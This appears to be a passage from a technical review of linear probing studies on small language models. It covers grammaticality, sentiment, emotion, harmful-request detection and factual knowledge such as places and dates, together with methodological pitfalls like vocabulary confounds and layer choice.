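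The distilled students were trained differently from ordinary small models. Each saw about 0.5 billion tokens (30,000 steps, with 32 sequences of 512 tokens per step), compared with 300 billion for Pythia, but its training data included the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary for every token. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 128 dimensions can hold these categories, but weaker evidence about what a model of 18 million parameters would learn from raw text.

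Pythia-70M, an ordinary model that is only somewhat larger, has six layers, a width of 512 and about 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) probed it with sentences generated from a grammar, which gave each sentence exact labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They fitted a separate logistic regression for each value of each concept. They required each probe to be accurate on its own concept and at chance on all the others, and their probes met both conditions.

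The second condition guards against a probe that tracks some other property of the sentence. Mueller and colleagues tested how easily this happens by making two concepts co-occur in the training data, for example by oversampling positive sentences about science. The probes did not get worse until the correlation between the concepts reached 0.5. If most of the medical texts in a dataset are also formal, a topic probe trained on it could therefore partly detect formality.

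Language models with as few as 14 million parameters already contain some information about names. *ToMMeR* (2026) uses a small add-on model to find the stretches of text that mention an entity, such as a person or a company, from early-layer activations. Across language models from 14 million to 15 billion parameters, the detected mentions overlap with a Dice score above 75%, so two models that each mark 100 mentions would have more than 75 in common. The add-on has up to 300,000 parameters, compared with 769 for a linear probe on GPT-2 small, so the result shows that the information is present but not whether a single direction carries it.

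### How much surface words explain

A topic probe may owe most of its accuracy to vocabulary. Sarkar and Deka report no word-count baseline, and averaging makes one especially important. Let $f_t$ be the share of a text's tokens that are token t, and $E_t$ that token's vector in Pythia's input table. Before the first layer has computed anything, the average activation is

$$\bar h = \sum_t f_t E_t$$

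The vector $\bar h$ is the text's word counts compressed into d numbers. Suppose the token vectors are random with length 1, the width is 128, and "de" makes up 4% of the tokens in French texts and almost none in English ones. In a French text, "de" then contributes 0.04 to the dot product of $\bar h$ with its own vector. The other tokens together add random noise of typical size $\sqrt{\sum f_t^2 / 128}$, which is about 0.009 if the squared shares add up to 0.01. One common word is therefore enough to separate the languages fairly well, and a probe can combine hundreds of words.

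Every layer adds to the residual stream, so much of this sum may remain at layer 12. An untrained model of the same width would probably score well on French, and quite possibly on legal and medical text, where words such as "plaintiff" and "patients" are frequent. The Pile takes its court opinions and biomedical papers from separate sources, so if the labels followed those sources, the probe could also have relied on their formatting.

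Surface clues help with inflection too. In English, "-ed" usually marks the past tense. GPT-2's tokenizer split 42% of the words in Li and Subramani's data into several tokens, so the last token will often be the ending. Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 in most languages, so the probes were not simply memorising words. But a probe that recognised endings would also be selective, because endings follow rules. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only each word's last few letters would show how much the model's use of context adds.

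A concept that is readable from surface words can still serve as a control for checking code, because swapped labels or mismatched prompts would ruin its score. But it may not reveal that the code saved the wrong layer, since French and inflection are readable at almost every layer. Word identity becomes less readable with depth, so it is a better test of whether the layers are in the right order.

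### Why a probe can succeed where a sparse autoencoder finds nothing

There is a theoretical reason to expect linear directions for concepts like these. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model text as the product of hidden discrete concepts, such as topic. Let $c_i$ run over all combinations of concept values, and let $f(x)$ be the final activation for a text x, the one that the output matrix multiplies. Under their assumptions, a model that predicts the next token well has

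$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

The bracket is a list with one log-probability for each combination, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a constant vector. Two inputs such as "king" and "queen" differ in a single concept. If the probabilities of separate concepts multiply, their logarithms add, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything the inputs share and leaves a difference that depends only on the concept that changed. The pair "men" and "women" should give roughly the same difference, so averaging over many such pairs recovers the concept's direction.

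The derivation assumes ample training data, a sufficiently expressive network and successful optimisation, and small models are the furthest from meeting these assumptions. It also applies only to the final activation, whereas many pipelines save a middle layer. It therefore gives a reason for linearity but not the model size at which a particular concept should appear.

Liu and colleagues draw a practical conclusion about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. They propose a supervised probe's performance as the upper limit for how well such features can recover a concept. The training objective makes the reason visible. The version that Sarkar and Deka trained on Pythia-410M has a list of 32,768 features and minimises

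$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation and $z_j$ is the strength of feature j. Suppose a concept adds an amount a to the activation along a direction of its own. Including it at strength z costs $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$. The cheapest choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if a is no larger than $\lambda/2$. The autoencoder therefore leaves out a weak signal even if it tracks the concept perfectly, while a probe can simply give that signal a large weight.

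An autoencoder can also spread one concept over many features. Mueller and colleagues measured this with sparse probes, which are limited to k features. Gurnee and colleagues had used the same restriction in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) to look for individual neurons that track a concept. The probes on the autoencoders' features generally stopped improving at about ten features. All the features together recovered the concepts almost perfectly, but the single best feature for each concept correlated with it much less than an ordinary probe did.

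That gap can be large. Suppose ten features are independent and normally distributed, and each one alone classifies 70% of texts correctly. Each feature's two class means are then about 1.05 standard deviations apart. Adding the ten features together multiplies this separation by $\sqrt{10}$, to about 3.3, and raises accuracy to 95%, although a search for a single "French feature" would find none better than 70%.

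Sarkar and Deka explain their narrow students in a similar way. They estimate that a layer of width d can hold about $d \cdot g(\alpha)$ features, where α is the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive and

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At layer 12 of Pythia-410M, the researchers counted 28,665 active features with α = 0.9924, which makes g about 27 features per dimension. By this estimate, a student of width 128 can hold 3,446 of these features and loses the other 88%. They argue that hundreds of features support a broad category such as French, and that the student keeps enough of the important ones. They did not train an autoencoder on the students, so the 88% comes only from the formula, but the probe scores are consistent with this explanation. A missing feature in a small model's autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model is too small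 for the concept, and fitting a probe is a quick way to check.

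## Grammaticality: separation that grows steadily with size

Ungrammatical sentences often lack the telltale words or endings that mark French text and past-tense verbs. In "These dogs likes to jump", for example, "likes" would be correct after "this dog", so a probe can detect the error only if the activation reflects how the verb relates to its subject. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, applied one probing method to 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters: the four GPT-2 models, nine Pythia models, four Qwen3 models, and eight models from Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo families.

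### How Li and Kim tested for grammaticality

Li and Kim test mainly on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, each covering one kind of error. All 25 models assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence more often than chance, which they treat as a precondition for finding grammaticality in the activations.

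For each sentence, they saved the final layer's activation at the closing punctuation mark. They then subtracted each token's mean activation so that a probe could not rely on the token's identity, for example by telling question marks from full stops. This also centres the activations, which matters because their mass-mean probe labels a sentence grammatical when $\theta \cdot x$ is above zero, and zero lies midway between the class means only if the activations are centred. Without centring, a probe with a good direction could have an accuracy near 50%.

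Li and Kim trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated every test 100 times with different random samples, using both real and shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes, and at least 5 percentage points higher on average. This is a low bar because shuffled probes score about 50%, so an accuracy of 55% can be enough, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57 under the normal approximation. A success means that the error is linearly decodable, but the separation may be far from clean.

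### Results from 14 million to 14 billion parameters

In the first experiment, Li and Kim trained the probes on LI-Adger, a collection of 4,066 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested them on BLiMP. LI-Adger mixes many kinds of error, and a probe trained on it can't exploit the templates that generated BLiMP's sentences.

The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 BLiMP sets (13.4%) for Pythia-14M and on 63 (94.0%) for Qwen3-14B. It succeeded on at least 27 sets for every model except Pythia-14M. Li and Kim plot the scores of GPT-2 medium to XL, Pythia-410M to 1.4B, Qwen3-0.6B and OLMo-1B without listing them, so the firmest figure for these models is the minimum of 27. Most of them probably exceed it, because the smaller Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small also reach it. Li and Kim describe Llama-3.2-1B as a moderate performer among the 25 models.

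Probe accuracy is modest even in the best models. In five models that Li and Kim identify as having the strongest signal, successful English probes averaged 66.6%, or an AUROC of roughly 0.73. An accuracy of 60% on a one-billion-parameter model is therefore no particular reason to suspect a bug in the code.

Wider activations are unlikely to explain the improvement with size. Suppose two class means are one standard deviation apart, with equal noise in every direction and 800 training sentences per class. By the formula given earlier for the mass-mean probe, accuracy would be 0.60 at Pythia-410M's width and 0.58 at Pythia-1.4B's. The extra width lowers accuracy in this example, so the real trend may be steeper than the measured one.

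Factors other than size also matter. The five strongest models are Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B. No Pythia model is among them, although Pythia-12B has about four times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B. Li and Kim pooled all the model families when they calculated correlations with size, so differences in training could explain part of the trend. A later section discusses these differences.

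### Before, at and after the error

For 40 of the BLiMP sets, annotations mark the word at which one sentence of each pair becomes ungrammatical. In a second experiment, Li and Kim trained probes on these sets at the token just before that word, the word itself, and the final punctuation mark. In the example about dogs, these positions are "dogs", "like" or "likes", and the full stop.

Probes should score at chance at the first position. At "dogs", the model has processed only "These dogs" in both sentences, so the two activations are identical and no probe can tell them apart. In some pairs an earlier word differs, as in "The dog likes" and "The dogs likes", but the sentence can still be completed grammatically after "dogs". If a probe clearly beats chance at this position, the cause is something other than grammaticality, possibly a fault in the code.

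Li and Kim's probes passed this check. When trained on single BLiMP sets, they scored between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above the shuffled probes, so the 5-point margin for success allows conservatively for this noise. The slight tendency to score below chance may have the same cause as the below-chance scores in PoolBench. Li and Kim describe sampling sentences rather than pairs, which can put one sentence of a pair in the training data and the other in the test data. If that is the cause, it would also slightly lower their scores at the other two positions whenever a probe was trained and tested on the same set.

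They tested every probe on all 40 sets, for 1,600 combinations per model and position. At the final punctuation mark, the success rate ranged from 7.81% for Pythia-14M to 94.38% for Llama-3.1-8B and averaged 55.9% over the 25 models. Model size accounted for 59.0% of the variance between models at this position and 51.5% at the word that causes the error.

Fewer probes succeeded at the erroneous word than at the end of the sentence, but the successful ones were more accurate on average. The activation at that word may mostly reflect the particular error, while the one at the end contains a more general signal. BLiMP groups its sets into phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. Consistent with this explanation, probes were more accurate within their own phenomenon than on others, by an average of 14.0 points at the erroneous word and 6.64 points at the end.

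Even so, leaving out all the combinations within a phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.20 points on average, so a direction learned from one kind of error often detects others. Some of this transfer reflects similarities between sets, since accuracy was higher when two sets had similar sentence lengths or shared more words. But transfer stayed well above the shuffled level after Li and Kim regressed these similarities out. The advantage of training and testing within one phenomenon was largest in small and medium-sized models, so anyone testing a small model should see the clearest separation that way.

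### Are the probes detecting improbable or odd sentences?

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe could score well by tracking probability alone. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual relation in the training data, taking grammatical examples from the least probable 20% of sentences and ungrammatical examples from the most probable 20%. A probe that tracked probability would learn the wrong direction and should fail on new data.

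Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and rose in some models by up to 6.12 points. Almost every probe that succeeded with ordinary training sentences also succeeded with the reversed ones. The exceptions were in the smallest models, where some probes may have relied partly on probability.

A grammaticality probe might detect oddness in general, since many grammatical sentences also sound odd, such as "The rock admired the idea". Li and Kim tested for this with 26 datasets of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, truth, or properties such as how easy the content is to picture. On average, 11.2% of the probes trained on grammaticality succeeded on these datasets, and 11.5% succeeded in the opposite direction. The overlap was strongest in GPT-2 large, so a grammaticality direction from that model is more likely than most to also pick up implausible or false sentences.

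Each set in another benchmark, SCaMP, has a plausible and an implausible version. Every sentence in the implausible version is odd, so a probe that detected only oddness could not separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Probes trained on the plausible version lost only 1.06 points of accuracy on the implausible one on average across models, and at most 4.34 points in any model.

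The last of these tests removes the shared signal directly. If φ is the mass-mean direction for a property such as plausibility, then

$$\theta_{\varphi} = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \varphi}{\lVert \varphi \rVert^2}\,\varphi$$

is the grammaticality direction with its component along φ taken out. Li and Kim tried this with the average direction of all 26 datasets, and again with whichever single direction was most similar to θ. Both versions performed much like the original probes, with the largest losses in the smaller models. As a check on the method, they subtracted the average of 26 grammaticality directions from other sets. That reduced the probes to chance, which is also good evidence that the different kinds of error share a direction.

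### A stronger probe on a model of one billion parameters

Li and Kim deliberately used a weak probe and always applied it to the final layer. Both choices probably lowered their scores. In tests of how often the probe ranked the grammatical sentence of a pair higher, it scored up to 13.4 points lower than a simple comparison of the two sentences' probabilities. It was furthest behind in small models, but in some large ones it was up to 6.89 points ahead.

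Grammaticality is probably easier to decode from the middle layers than from the final one. *Decoding Probing* (2024) trained classifiers on BLiMP at each layer and found that the first third of GPT-2's layers already captures much of the information about grammaticality. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that middle layers generally work best, and they chose layer 10 of 16 for Llama-3.2-1B.

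They trained logistic regression instead of a mass-mean probe, and used far more data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and novels and made an ungrammatical version of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. The training data included no natural grammatical errors, yet on BLiMP the probe ranked 84% of pairs correctly for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 79% when ranking by probability. The shortfall that Li and Kim found in small models therefore doesn't apply to all probes, at least at one billion parameters.

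The same probe's AUROC on BLiMP was only 0.73 to 0.74. AUROC also counts comparisons between sentences about different things, which are harder than ranking the two sentences of a pair. Paired sentences share almost all their words, so most influences on the score other than grammaticality cancel. The table breaks the scores down by phenomenon, with an example of each kind of error.

| Phenomenon | Example of an error | AUROC, Llama-3.2-1B | Pairs ranked correctly by probe, 1B | Pairs ranked correctly by probability, 1B | AUROC, Llama-3.1-8B |
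|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this dogs | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Irregular forms | the broke vase | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Subject and verb | the dogs likes | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Reflexive agreement | the cats licked itself | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Argument structure | Ann slept Tom | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Negative polarity | she has ever left | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
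| Control and raising | there was unable to be a problem | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Quantifiers | nobody read at most two books | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Binding | Ann said that Tom helped herself | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Filler and gap | she knows that Tom found | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Ellipsis | Ann has one red cup and Tom has two red | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Islands | whose did she wear hat | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

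Agreement and word-form errors are the easiest to detect, and both usually involve words that are close together. No phenomenon reaches the 0.95 required for "cleanly linear". But a probe trained on agreement errors would probably detect them better than one trained on scrambled sentences.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama does better than Llama-3.2-1B on eight phenomena and worse on four. Its overall AUROC on BLiMP is 0.76, only slightly higher than the smaller model's. On CoLA, a benchmark of single sentences with acceptability labels, the 95% interval rises from 0.78–0.80 for the smaller model to 0.81–0.82 for the larger. On the SyntaxGym benchmark, it falls from 0.66–0.70 to 0.61–0.66. Llama-3.2-1B also beats the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 on all three benchmarks. With a good layer and a stronger probe, model size seems to matter much less above one billion parameters than Li and Kim's results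 suggest. Wang and colleagues tested no models below one billion parameters, so their results don't show whether this also holds between 14 million and one billion.

The English direction transfers only weakly to other languages in a model this small. On Llama-3.2-1B, Wang and colleagues' English-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.68 on Swedish, 0.59 on Dutch, Italian and Russian, and 0.57 on Japanese and Chinese. Li and Kim sometimes found much stronger transfer, but they tested it only in their five strongest models, the smallest of which has 3 billion parameters.

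Scrambled sentences are much easier to detect than BLiMP's errors. When Wang and colleagues trained a probe on BLiMP and tested it on their scrambled sentences, the AUROC was 0.97 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.97 to 0.98 for the larger models. These scores pass the 0.95 threshold, but the probe was not compared with a nonlinear one. Vocabulary could explain part of the score, because the inserted words were drawn evenly from a word list, which makes rare words unusually common. Testing on shuffled sentences alone would rule this out, because shuffling doesn't change the word counts.

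## Sentiment, emotion and harmful requests

Sentiment and harmful requests are easier first tests of extraction code than grammaticality, for which a correct pipeline may reach an AUROC of only about 0.75 on a one-billion-parameter model. Small models have high published scores for telling positive from negative text and harmful from harmless requests, although some of the scores for harmful requests are probably high largely because the datasets differ in other ways.

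### The sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that separates positive from negative text. They generated short reviews, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", by filling the gaps in a template with either two positive or two negative words from a set of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. They fitted directions to the residual stream at the adjective, and kept 30 adjectives and all the verbs for testing.

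They found the direction in five ways, including the mass-mean difference and logistic regression described earlier. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters without labels, and the direction is the line between the cluster centres. Principal component analysis (PCA), which also uses no labels, takes the first principal component as the direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to have the largest possible effect on the model's answer.

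| Method | Cosine with mean difference | Words classified correctly | Negated words that changed sign | Toy reviews reversed | Real phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 80% | 89% | 82% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 89% | 100% | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 81% | 78% | 73% | 12% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 96% | 100% | 54% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 96% | 73% | 15% |

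The first three columns of results are for GPT-2 small and the last two for Pythia-1.4B. The directions are very similar, given that two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. K-means and PCA find nearly the same direction without labels, so sentiment must be the main difference between these activations. Finding the direction without labels is easier in a template full of emotional adjectives than it would be in ordinary text.

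For the word test, Tigges and colleagues scored tokens from a large collection of web text, took the top and bottom 0.1%, and used GPT-4 to classify each as positive or negative in context. The test leaves out the other 99.8% of tokens, most of which are neutral.

The last two columns come from a causal test that replaces one prompt's component along the direction with that of another prompt of equal length and opposite sentiment. If the model's preferred answer reverses, the direction affects the output. The real phrases come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews with human labels. DAS does best partly because it is trained to produce this effect. Random directions reversed at most 0.6% of answers, so the 17% for the mean difference is a modest but real effect. Directions fitted near the middle of the model generalized best to the real phrases.

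Tigges and colleagues report that, in models from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, clusters fitted to the adjectives generally classified new adjectives and verbs very accurately. More complicated sentiment tasks need a larger model. Pythia-2.8B was the smallest that could predict how a character feels about an invitation from a text in which one character loves parties and another hates them. They also say it is the smallest model with hints of the direction working on French, although one of their illustrations shows this in Pythia-1.4B.

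Some information about sentiment moves from emotional words to punctuation. On reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Gurnee and Tegmark got better results using the full stop after a headline, which fits this pattern. Saving the activation at the final punctuation mark is therefore a reasonable default for sentiment too.

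### Sentiment and emotion in Qwen2.5-0.5B

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations over each text's tokens in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B (layer 14 of 24) and Qwen2.5-3B (layer 18). They trained logistic regressions on SST-2, the two-class version of the treebank, and on tweets. They also computed a mean-difference direction for each of eight emotions from 7,417 emotion-labelled texts. The last column gives the average AUROC for telling one emotion from six others.

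| Model | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 AUROC | Tweets accuracy | Tweets AUROC | Seven emotions, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 89.1% | 0.959 | 91.7% | 0.974 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 91.3% | 0.969 | 93.5% | 0.982 | 0.896 |

The smaller model passes the 0.95 threshold on both sentiment datasets, though Khan and colleagues did not fit a nonlinear probe. AUROC is only about 0.01 higher in the model with six times as many parameters. On SST-2, which has 872 test sentences, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.007, so the gain could be due to chance. The evidence for a small gain is stronger on the tweet dataset because it is seven times as large.

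Individual emotions separate less well than positive and negative sentiment. The AUROC of 0.876 for emotions puts the class means about 1.6 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.5 for the sentiment AUROC of 0.959. This is probably partly because sadness, anger, fear and disgust share many negative words. The comparison isn't exact, since the emotion directions came from a simpler method and different texts. The emotion scores may also be slightly high because Khan and colleagues chose the layer using the same data.

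Much of the sentiment direction lies in the space spanned by the emotion directions. In the smaller model, that space captures 50% of the squared length of the SST-2 sentiment direction, compared with 0.8% for a random space of the same dimension. A logistic regression on only the eight emotion scores classified 82% of SST-2 sentences correctly. Accuracy was no better in the 3B model, at 79%.

These emotion scores depend on removing the leading principal components of emotionally neutral texts from the mean-difference directions, a step that a new pipeline could easily omit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the raw directions had an average AUROC of only 0.616 across all layers and eight emotions, so someone who skipped this step might well conclude that their code was broken. When Khan and colleagues removed the components, the average rose to 0.883. At layer 14 they removed a single component, which accounted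 for 99.74% of the variance in neutral texts.

Probes seem to decode emotion best from the middle of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe accuracy peaks by layer 10 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tested probes at five depths, and they did best halfway through Llama-3.2-3B and three quarters of the way through Qwen3-4B. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found linear directions for 171 emotion concepts in a large model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

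### Harmful requests in base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning trains a base model further to answer requests, and usually to refuse harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested the base and tuned versions of four small models and found little difference in how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

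The directions came from 100 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 100 ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, and included three datasets not used in the fitting. Base models have no chat format, so the main comparison used plain prompts and took the largest value of each activation entry over all tokens. The table gives the AUROC of the mean-difference direction. The third column of scores shows results for the base model's direction on the tuned model, and the last shows results from the final token of a prompt in chat format.

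| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Base direction on tuned model | Tuned, last token in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.989 |

The lower score for the tuned Qwen3.5 model seems to come from the choice of layer. A small validation set selected layer 10 for the base model and layer 22 for the tuned one. At layer 10, the tuned model's own direction scores about 0.987, the same as the base model's.

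Gemma's base and tuned directions are 73° apart, compared with 17° to 39° in the other families, so the base direction works less well on its tuned model. Refitting the direction restores the score, so researchers should do this when they move from a base model to its chat version.

Using different tokens to compute the activation can change the direction just as much. In the four tuned models, the direction computed from the maximum over tokens is on average 73° from the one computed from the last token, although both separate the prompts well. Tigges and colleagues' five methods agreed because they all used the same activations. A low cosine similarity with a published direction is therefore weak evidence of a bug unless both pipelines use the same tokens.

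Size makes little difference in this range. The larger Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 9 billion parameters, score 0.98 to 0.99. On different data, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a mean AUROC of about 0.98 for a Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters.

AUROC scores this close to 1 hide differences that would matter in a filter. Llorente-Saguer also optimised the direction for ranking on the tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, which raised the AUROC from 0.975 to 0.988. The share of harmful prompts caught rose from 65% to 83% at a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts.

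Billa gives a similar figure, a separability of 0.988 at the middle layer of the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, in a study of steering that a later section covers. It is based on only 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and Billa doesn't state that they were separate from the prompts used to fit the direction. If they were the same, the score could be inflated. Suppose the activations contain only noise, spread equally over k directions. A mean-difference direction fitted to n examples per class then separates those same examples by about

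$$\Delta \approx \sqrt{2k/n}$$

standard deviations, even when the labels are random. With n = 40, noise in 200 directions is enough for an AUROC of 0.987, and this model has a width of 2,048. Separability was only 0.65 to 0.88 in the first three layers, however, so overfitting alone doesn't guarantee a high score here. Llorente-Saguer's 0.998 for the same model is stronger evidence because it comes from 1,420 new prompts.

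Results from Qwen2.5-0.5B can also mislead people testing a pipeline. When prompts are scored by the maximum over tokens, the mean-difference direction's AUROC falls below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 and recovers by layer 22. The last token gives good results at layers 12 and 14, so the information is available in the middle of the model. Scoring prompts by the angle of their activation, which ignores its length, also keeps the AUROC above 0.95 throughout.

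The first token is a likely cause. In many language models, its activation in the middle layers is far larger than those of the other tokens, so it can dominate a maximum over tokens. It could also explain why a single component dominated Khan and colleagues' emotion directions. An average over T tokens contains the first token's activation divided by T, so the averages for texts of different lengths would differ mainly along the direction of that activation. This is easy to test by leaving the first token out of the average or maximum.

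### Concept or vocabulary?

Negation can test whether a sentiment probe responds to more than individual words. For example, "You never fail" is positive although "fail" is negative. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 such examples and compared the negated word's score after layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2 small. The score along the mean-difference direction changed sign in 89% of cases. After the first layer, the score mostly reflects the word itself, while after later layers it also reflects the "never" before it. Negation can also be used to check layer order, because code that swaps early and late layers would show the change in reverse.

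For emotions, vocabulary can explain most of a probe's success. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a linear probe assigned 63.6% of new texts to the right emotion category, where guessing would get 10%. A classifier that used only word counts, with more weight on rarer words, got 54.6%. Word counts alone therefore gave about five sixths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

Probe results for harmful requests are harder to interpret because the harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets. All the harmful prompts in AdvBench end in a full stop, and almost none of the harmless prompts in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer found that this difference alone separates the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed the final punctuation before fitting any directions. A probe on the last token of unedited prompts would get an almost perfect score by detecting the full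 stop.

Other differences between the collections probably remain. A randomly chosen direction should score 0.5, give or take 0.015, but in the eight models above it scored between 0.57 and 0.74, with its sign flipped where needed. Prompt length could cause this, since the maximum over more tokens tends to be larger. How improbable the prompt is under the model is a less likely explanation for the harm scores, because it scored at most 0.61 in these models.

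Llorente-Saguer also tested the optimised directions on 250 harmless prompts with alarming words from the XSTest benchmark, such as one asking how to kill a computer process. The directions separated AdvBench from XSTest with an average AUROC of 0.998, slightly higher than the 0.992 for AdvBench against ordinary Alpaca instructions. If the directions mainly detected alarming words, XSTest should have been harder to separate from AdvBench. But XSTest prompts are mostly questions and AdvBench prompts are mostly commands, so the directions may have detected the form of the request.

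*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a better-controlled test on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its probes were trained on harmful and harmless prompts from XSTest, where alarming words appear in both classes, and they still separated the two. On OR-Bench, an independent benchmark, they flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts at the default cut-off, and 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. Half-billion-parameter models are unlikely to do better. A small model that scores 0.98 on AdvBench and Alpaca may therefore do much worse on prompts that differ only in intent.

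Sarcasm would be a harder test for a sentiment probe, and none of the experiments above isolates it. In "Great, another three-hour sequel", every clue to the sarcasm comes after "great", so only the activations at later tokens can reflect it. Averaging activations over the sentence would therefore mix the literal meaning with the intended one. Clearly positive and negative reviews are safer for checking code, because a failure on sarcastic reviews could easily come from the model rather than the code.

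## Places, dates and factual relations

A probe can classify a review it has never seen because the evidence is in the text, but much of the evidence about a person or place is missing from the name. Nothing in "Dante Alighieri" gives the year 1321, so a probe trained on other people's names can find Dante's death date only if the model learned roughly when he lived. The model has to learn separate facts about each person and place, which training may not have covered, while a single direction for French works for every French text. Dates are also graded labels, so the size of an error matters. A probe that dates Dante's death to 1600 correctly places it before 1900, but the error still lowers its R².

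The working standard for "cleanly linear" uses AUROC, which needs two classes. One way to convert is to divide the labels at their median, for instance into early and late deaths. If labels and predictions are jointly normal, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{R^2/2}$$

By this formula, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to an R² of about 0.84.

### Six collections of names

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted ridge probes at every layer of three Llama-2 models and of six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the probes to predict coordinates for three collections of places, and dates for collections of people, works and headlines. The table gives held-out R² for Llama-2 at 60% of the model's depth.

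| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
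| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Model size matters most when names are obscure or dates are hard to determine. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 0.03 for world places, 0.14 for New York places and 0.18 for headlines. The New York collection consists largely of schools, churches, bridges and housing projects that few texts mention.

Gurnee and Tegmark plot the Pythia scores without listing them. They report that larger models consistently did better and that Pythia did much worse than Llama-2, a gap they attribute to Pythia's smaller training corpus. The closest model with listed scores is Pythia-2.8B, which Barenholtz (2026) probed on the same data in *World Properties without World Models*. R² was 0.74 for world places and 0.70 for year of death, or AUROCs of roughly 0.92 and 0.90 by the formula above. Pythia-410M, 1B and 1.4B should score lower,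 so none is likely to meet the standard on either collection.

### How much the name gives away

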